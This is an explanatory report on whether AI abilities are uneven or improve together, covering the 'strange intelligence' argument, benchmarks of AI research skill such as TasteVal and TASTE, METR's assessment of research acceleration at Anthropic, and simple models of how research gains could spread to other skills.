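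Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up around the time companies released the first reasoning models in 2024, but its evidence comes mainly from programming and mathematics. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check, which is a reason to expect wider gaps between AI systems' abilities.

Better measurements would also need to separate real unevenness from luck. *GENSTRAT* (2026) does this for strategy games. It predicts how well a model should play each game from its results at similar games, then measures how far the actual results differ from the predictions after allowing for chance. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the remaining difference was 0.05, small compared with the jumps of 0.20 that the researchers put into artificial data to test the method. Repeating this measurement on each new generation of models,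 with a fixed set of varied tasks, could show whether their abilities are becoming more even.

Morris and colleagues expect AI systems' abilities to stay uneven. They acknowledge the alternative view that this unevenness is temporary, because a sufficiently advanced system could teach itself whatever it was bad at. To do that, the system would have to find its own weaknesses and obtain the data to fix them.

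### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel draw a more radical conclusion from uneven profiles, arguing that minds cannot be ranked on a single scale of intelligence without arbitrary choices. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and consider a mind more general if it can handle a wider range of goals and environments. The choices are arbitrary, in their view, because there are countless goals and environments and no correct way to weigh them against one another.

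Suppose a machine scores 90 in mathematics and 30 in vision, while a person scores 50 and 80. With equal weights, the person has the higher average, 65 to 60. If mathematics counts double, the machine has the higher average, 70 to 60. Basing the weights on human abilities would unfairly favour what people happen to be good at, just as judging intelligence by the ability to communicate by echolocation would favour dolphins.

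Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human minds "familiar intelligence" and expect AI to remain "strange intelligence", with a mixture of strengths and weaknesses that no typical person has. They therefore argue that a high score on an IQ test doesn't show that an AI has broad human-like abilities, and that a ridiculous mistake, such as misreading a clock, doesn't show that it lacks general intelligence. Tiny changes to a photograph can make an image-recognition program give an absurd answer, but people also fall for optical illusions in ways that might look absurd to a different kind of mind.

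Chilson and Schwitzgebel's case against a single scale is weaker when abilities correlate. They say that reducing intelligence to one number loses a great deal of information to the extent that the correlations are weak. They cite the very different talents of animal species and Howard Gardner's theory that people have several separate intelligences. But human test scores consistently correlate positively, and AI benchmark scores usually correlate even more strongly. For the abilities these tests cover, one number keeps much of the information. Chilson and Schwitzgebel could answer that the tests cover only a small, rather human-centered selection of possible tasks.

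A stronger reply is that many comparisons don't need weights. GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 on all ten abilities in the table, and higher on seven, so it is level or ahead under any set of weights. The choice of weights matters when each side is better at something, as in comparing GPT-5 with a chimpanzee, or a future AI with a person.

Hendrycks and colleagues had already offered a different defence of a single measure in 2025. They compare a mind to an engine, whose parts together produce one quantity, horsepower, and whose weakest part limits the whole. Models use strong abilities to compensate for weak ones, for example by rereading a very long transcript because they can't form lasting memories. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that these workarounds can make AI look more general than it is, and can lead people to think intelligence is too uneven to understand systematically. The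 analogy supports a single measure of output better than it supports a single cause, because an engine's parts can be repaired separately.

Even if Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that no ranking is uniquely correct, a single improvement could still improve many abilities. Computers have no uniquely correct ranking either, since one may be better for video and another for databases, but a faster processor speeds up nearly every program a computer runs.

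## AI research ability and its spread to other skills

Better AI research could work like that faster processor, because developers use research to improve everything else a model does. Getting better at reading clocks improves only that skill, but a model that gets better at AI research can help its developers find a training method that improves many skills at once. It can also help them build missing skills one by one, by gathering data and writing practice tasks for each. Good started from this ability, and it is the most natural choice for G in Chalmers's version of the argument.

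### Four kinds of work

AI researchers write and run code, choose which experiments to run, interpret the results and decide which problems deserve attention. If intelligence is a bundle of separate skills, AI could become excellent at coding but stay poor at choosing problems, and the work left to people would limit the pace of research. If coding takes half of a researcher's time, instant coding would only double that pace. For a tenfold speed-up, AI has to take over or speed up at least 90% of the work.

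OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

AI agents are uneven even at coding. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* post (November 2026) covers how well agents do on different parts of the company's own research. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that they succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs and finished 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. But they failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs trained models.

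### Choosing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well models choose experiments, separately from how well they code. The model under test describes each experiment in words, and a second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the results. The eight tasks include selecting pretraining data and making a model resist hostile prompts. Each attempt can use one H100, a chip common in AI work, for up to 40 hours.

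Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At least two experts attempted each task, with the same coding model and the same limits, and the best attempt became the standard. If the expert needed 20 hours on the chip to reach a result and a model needed 10, the model scored 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37, while GPT-4 from 2023 scored 0.03. The interval is wide because there are only eight tasks and models' scores vary greatly between them. Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in the trend. The best models' scores doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and have doubled every three months since, a sixteenfold increase per year.

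The quality of the models' final results has improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no clear change of pace. The two measures can diverge because progress on a task slows over time. Suppose an expert reaches a score of 0.95 after 20 hours and 1.00 after 40. A model that is always 0.05 ahead reaches 1.00 in half the time, so it counts as twice as efficient, although its final result is only 5% better. The three-month doubling is therefore a good measure of saved computing time but not of how much the research has improved.

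Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas by having a model compare 540 of the models' final submissions with the published literature. It found no entirely new component in any of them, but the experts' submissions had none either. Most people and most of the better models combined known methods, so the tasks may leave little room for invention.

### Interpreting results and setting direction

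Models were weaker at interpreting results. The best human experts began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it couldn't reliably distinguish a real improvement from luck.

Researchers can also skip an experiment if they can predict its result. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. Models have closed about half the gap between the accuracy of the simplest guess, that the next score will equal the last one, and the limit that random variation sets on any prediction. On the present trend, they would not close 90% of it until October 2030. Prediction is improving steadily, without a surge like the recent one in efficiency.

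Evidence on setting direction is thinner, because it can take years to find out whether a problem was worth choosing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) compared models' choices with experienced researchers' opinions. Models read 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and picked the better one in each. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% agreement among the researchers themselves. With so few pairs, the model's true rate could be anywhere from about 50% to 70%. Experienced researchers also sometimes back the wrong project, so a model that agrees with them isn't necessarily right.

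METR's update of 20 November also included tasks that require judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) extends METR's earlier measurements of task length to more open-ended tasks and to tasks that would take people far longer. According to Newsroom America's summary, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the length of task that models can complete is still growing exponentially where software can check the answer. But when models designed new tests of AI ability, METR's staff judged none of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

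A count of useful tests can hide progress, because a near miss scores zero, just like a hopeless attempt. Still, these results and the TASTE scores suggest that models are much further behind people at deciding what is worth doing than at choosing experiments for a problem they are given.

The skills involved in AI research have improved together, but by very different amounts. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that companies may not yet be training models directly to choose experiments, and that this skill may be improving as a by-product of general progress. If so, it would be an important case of transfer, because an intelligence explosion would begin in AI research. But outsiders can't check what companies train their models to do, and the companies have an obvious reason to train them on AI research.

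Models' efficiency at choosing experiments has also begun to rise faster relative to their general ability. Before December 2025, it doubled with every 15.7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and since then it has doubled with every 4.6. This could be because a single growing ability helps more with research once it passes a certain level, or because companies started training models for research.

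### The pace of progress at Anthropic

If AI is already speeding up AI research, the effect should show up at the companies that use it most. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

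The published evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives these figures:

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
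| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR suggests that the figure of 1.4 may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Unreleased models also matter, because someone who looks only at public models can argue that there was one jump and otherwise no change of pace (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

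Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain why Anthropic's models are improving faster. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, if the pace of improvement has doubled, it would have risen to about 1.2 times its earlier level without AI's help.

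Readers have to take much of this on trust because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year, but Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

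Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) how much faster the researchers themselves must be working. Models improve through better methods and more computing power for training. If only the methods are improving faster, she estimates that they must improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. In her simple model, doubling the rate at which researchers find better methods takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much, because labour alone can't replace experiments. The researchers would therefore be working four to nine times as fast. She raises the estimate to about ten times because researchers use up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

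If researchers are working ten times faster, AI must be helping with at least 90% of their work, which probably includes much more than coding. But Cotra's figure depends on her model, and people often misjudge how much a tool speeds them up.

Faster AI research won't necessarily lead to explosive progress. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) describes a loop with three steps: more capable models do more research labour, that labour adds to the total research effort, and the effort produces more capable models. Progress can keep accelerating without more computers only if the whole loop is strong enough. Davidson thinks METR's findings greatly strengthen the case for the first step but add little on the second, where a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress.

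The restriction to well-specified tasks matters even more for the dispute between the unitary and bundle views. A general index that rises twice as fast suggests that better research is improving many skills, but it doesn't show how. Anthropic could have found methods that improve everything at once, or its AI agents could have helped separate teams improve separate skills. The index is also a poor guide to skills that benchmarks measure badly. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) checks forecasts of how long a task AI can complete against internal data from two companies. At an 80% success rate, one extrapolation from benchmarks predicts lengths 33 times those OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times those Google found.

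### Whether progress has sped up elsewhere

In April, Epoch AI used four measures to test whether AI progress in general had accelerated. Progress had clearly sped up since 2023 on three of them: Epoch's capabilities index, METR's measure of task length and an index of mathematics tests. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

The exception was WeirdML, which tests how well models write machine-learning programs for unusual data sets. Of the four, it is probably the most similar to AI research, yet its scores rose at a steady rate. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that companies have not trained models for such conditions. If that explains the steady rate, the faster progress on the other measures did not transfer to a fairly similar kind of programming.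 But the WeirdML data go back only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so a modest change of pace could be hard to detect.

The study does not establish whether progress also sped up outside programming and mathematics. Success rates on the Remote Labor Index, which covers a wider range of work, have risen steeply, but the rise could have come from programming and mathematics skills transferring to other work or from companies training models on office and design work.

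### If part of each gain spreads

Suppose, for illustration, that AI research ability doubles every year and that a fraction k of each doubling spreads to other skills. Those skills then improve by a factor of 2ᵏ a year and 2⁵ᵏ over five years, so their progress depends heavily on how much transfers.

| Fraction that spreads (k) | Research ability after five years | Other skills after five years |
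|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 times better | 32 times better |
| 0.3 | 32 times better | 2.8 times better |
| 0.1 | 32 times better | 1.4 times better |
| 0 | 32 times better | Unchanged |

At k = 0.3, the other skills take almost 17 years to become 32 times better. Chalmers's condition that G "loosely track" H holds for any k above zero, because the other skills would eventually pass any level if research ability kept growing. But it matters a great deal for a forecast whether the 32-fold improvement takes five years or 17.

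Nobody knows the value of k. In the training experiments, results on untrained tasks ranged from losses to gains about two-thirds as large as the direct gain, but those experiments measured the effect of practising a task. A better research method might have a much higher k than a better search agent. The value could also differ between skills, so a model might gain a great deal in chemistry and nothing in negotiation.

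### Building skills one at a time

Suppose that k is zero, as it is on the strictest bundle view. An AI company has ten researchers and lacks 100 skills, each of which takes ten researcher-years to build. Building them all takes 1,000 researcher-years, so the ten researchers need a century at constant productivity.

If the researchers' productivity doubles every year because AI does more and more of the work, they finish in about six years. After t years, they have done

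10 × (2ᵗ − 1) / ln 2

researcher-years of work, where ln 2 is about 0.69. This reaches 1,000 when t is about 6.1.

| Year | Skills built at constant productivity | Skills built if productivity doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 10 |
| 5 | 5 | 45 |
| 6 | 6 | 91 |

More than half of the skills appear after the fifth year, even though no skill has helped with any other. To an outside observer, this would look much like a single capacity improving rapidly.

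The number of missing skills matters little if research productivity keeps doubling. Building 1,000 skills instead of 100 would take 1,000 years at constant productivity, but only about nine and a half years if productivity doubled every year. Hanson's thousands of separate modules would therefore delay an intelligence explosion by only a few years if AI could build the modules and research productivity kept doubling, so the bundle view does not by itself rule out an explosion. Drexler's development services, which build whatever service is missing, work on the same principle.

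The argument depends on AI being good at building skills. Some evidence is encouraging, since TasteVal's tasks include selecting training data and training existing models further, which are ordinary steps in teaching a model something new. Claude Opus 5.5 cost an average of $282 per attempt, including the coding model and the chip, compared with $9,123 for a human expert, so a company could afford to run many such projects at once.

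But whoever builds a skill into a model also needs a way to tell whether the model has acquired it. Jaffe and Sherburn removed the scoring program and practice test from four of their tasks, so models had to devise their own measures of progress. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the expert's, and the older Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four tasks, the drops could be due to chance, and the experts had the scoring program when they did the tasks. Still, the drops and METR's finding that none of the AI-designed tests was useful suggest that automated skill-building would work best where people have already defined success.

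### Skills that need slow contact with the world

The illustration assumes that developers can build every skill from available data, feedback and experiments, and that more productive researchers always finish sooner. Sceptics doubt both assumptions for many of the skills that matter most outside computing. AI research is unusually quick to check. Scoring a submission in TasteVal typically takes less than ten minutes, so more than 50,000 could be scored in a year, even one at a time. A doctor may have to follow patients for years to learn whether a treatment prevents heart attacks, and a diplomat may never learn whether another approach would have worked better.

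Reinforcement learning is also harder to apply, as Newsroom America notes, where success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm.

Suppose each of the 100 skills also requires five consecutive trials of a year each. If researchers start the last skills in the sixth year, they finish in about the eleventh, however productive they are. The trials delay them, but the work still takes far less than a century. If scarce patients, laboratories or factories limit the trials to ten skills at a time, the 100 skills go through in ten groups of five years each, which takes 50 years. Growth in research ability then hardly matters after the first few years, because researchers spend nearly all the time waiting for results.

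A better researcher could reduce the number of trials. Claude Opus 5.5 needed 2.3 times less computing time than the experts, and if AI reduced the number of trials by the same factor, five would become two or three. Nobody has shown that such efficiency carries over from ten-minute tests to year-long ones. Claude Fable 5.1's tendency not to repeat experiments would also do much more harm in year-long tests, since following up a lucky result could waste a year.

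Simulation is another way to save time. Drug researchers already use software to estimate how well a molecule will bind to its target before anyone makes it, although they still have to test promising drugs on patients. Food scientists don't yet have an equally quick substitute for tasting. According to *TasteBench*, testing whether a plant-based food tastes like the animal product it imitates requires expensive panels of human tasters, which slow each round of design. *TasteBench* compiles more than 21,000 human evaluations of 215 foods to help AI models learn to predict the panels' verdicts. A good enough model could reject most bad recipes before a panel meets, but its training data had to come from people who ate the food.
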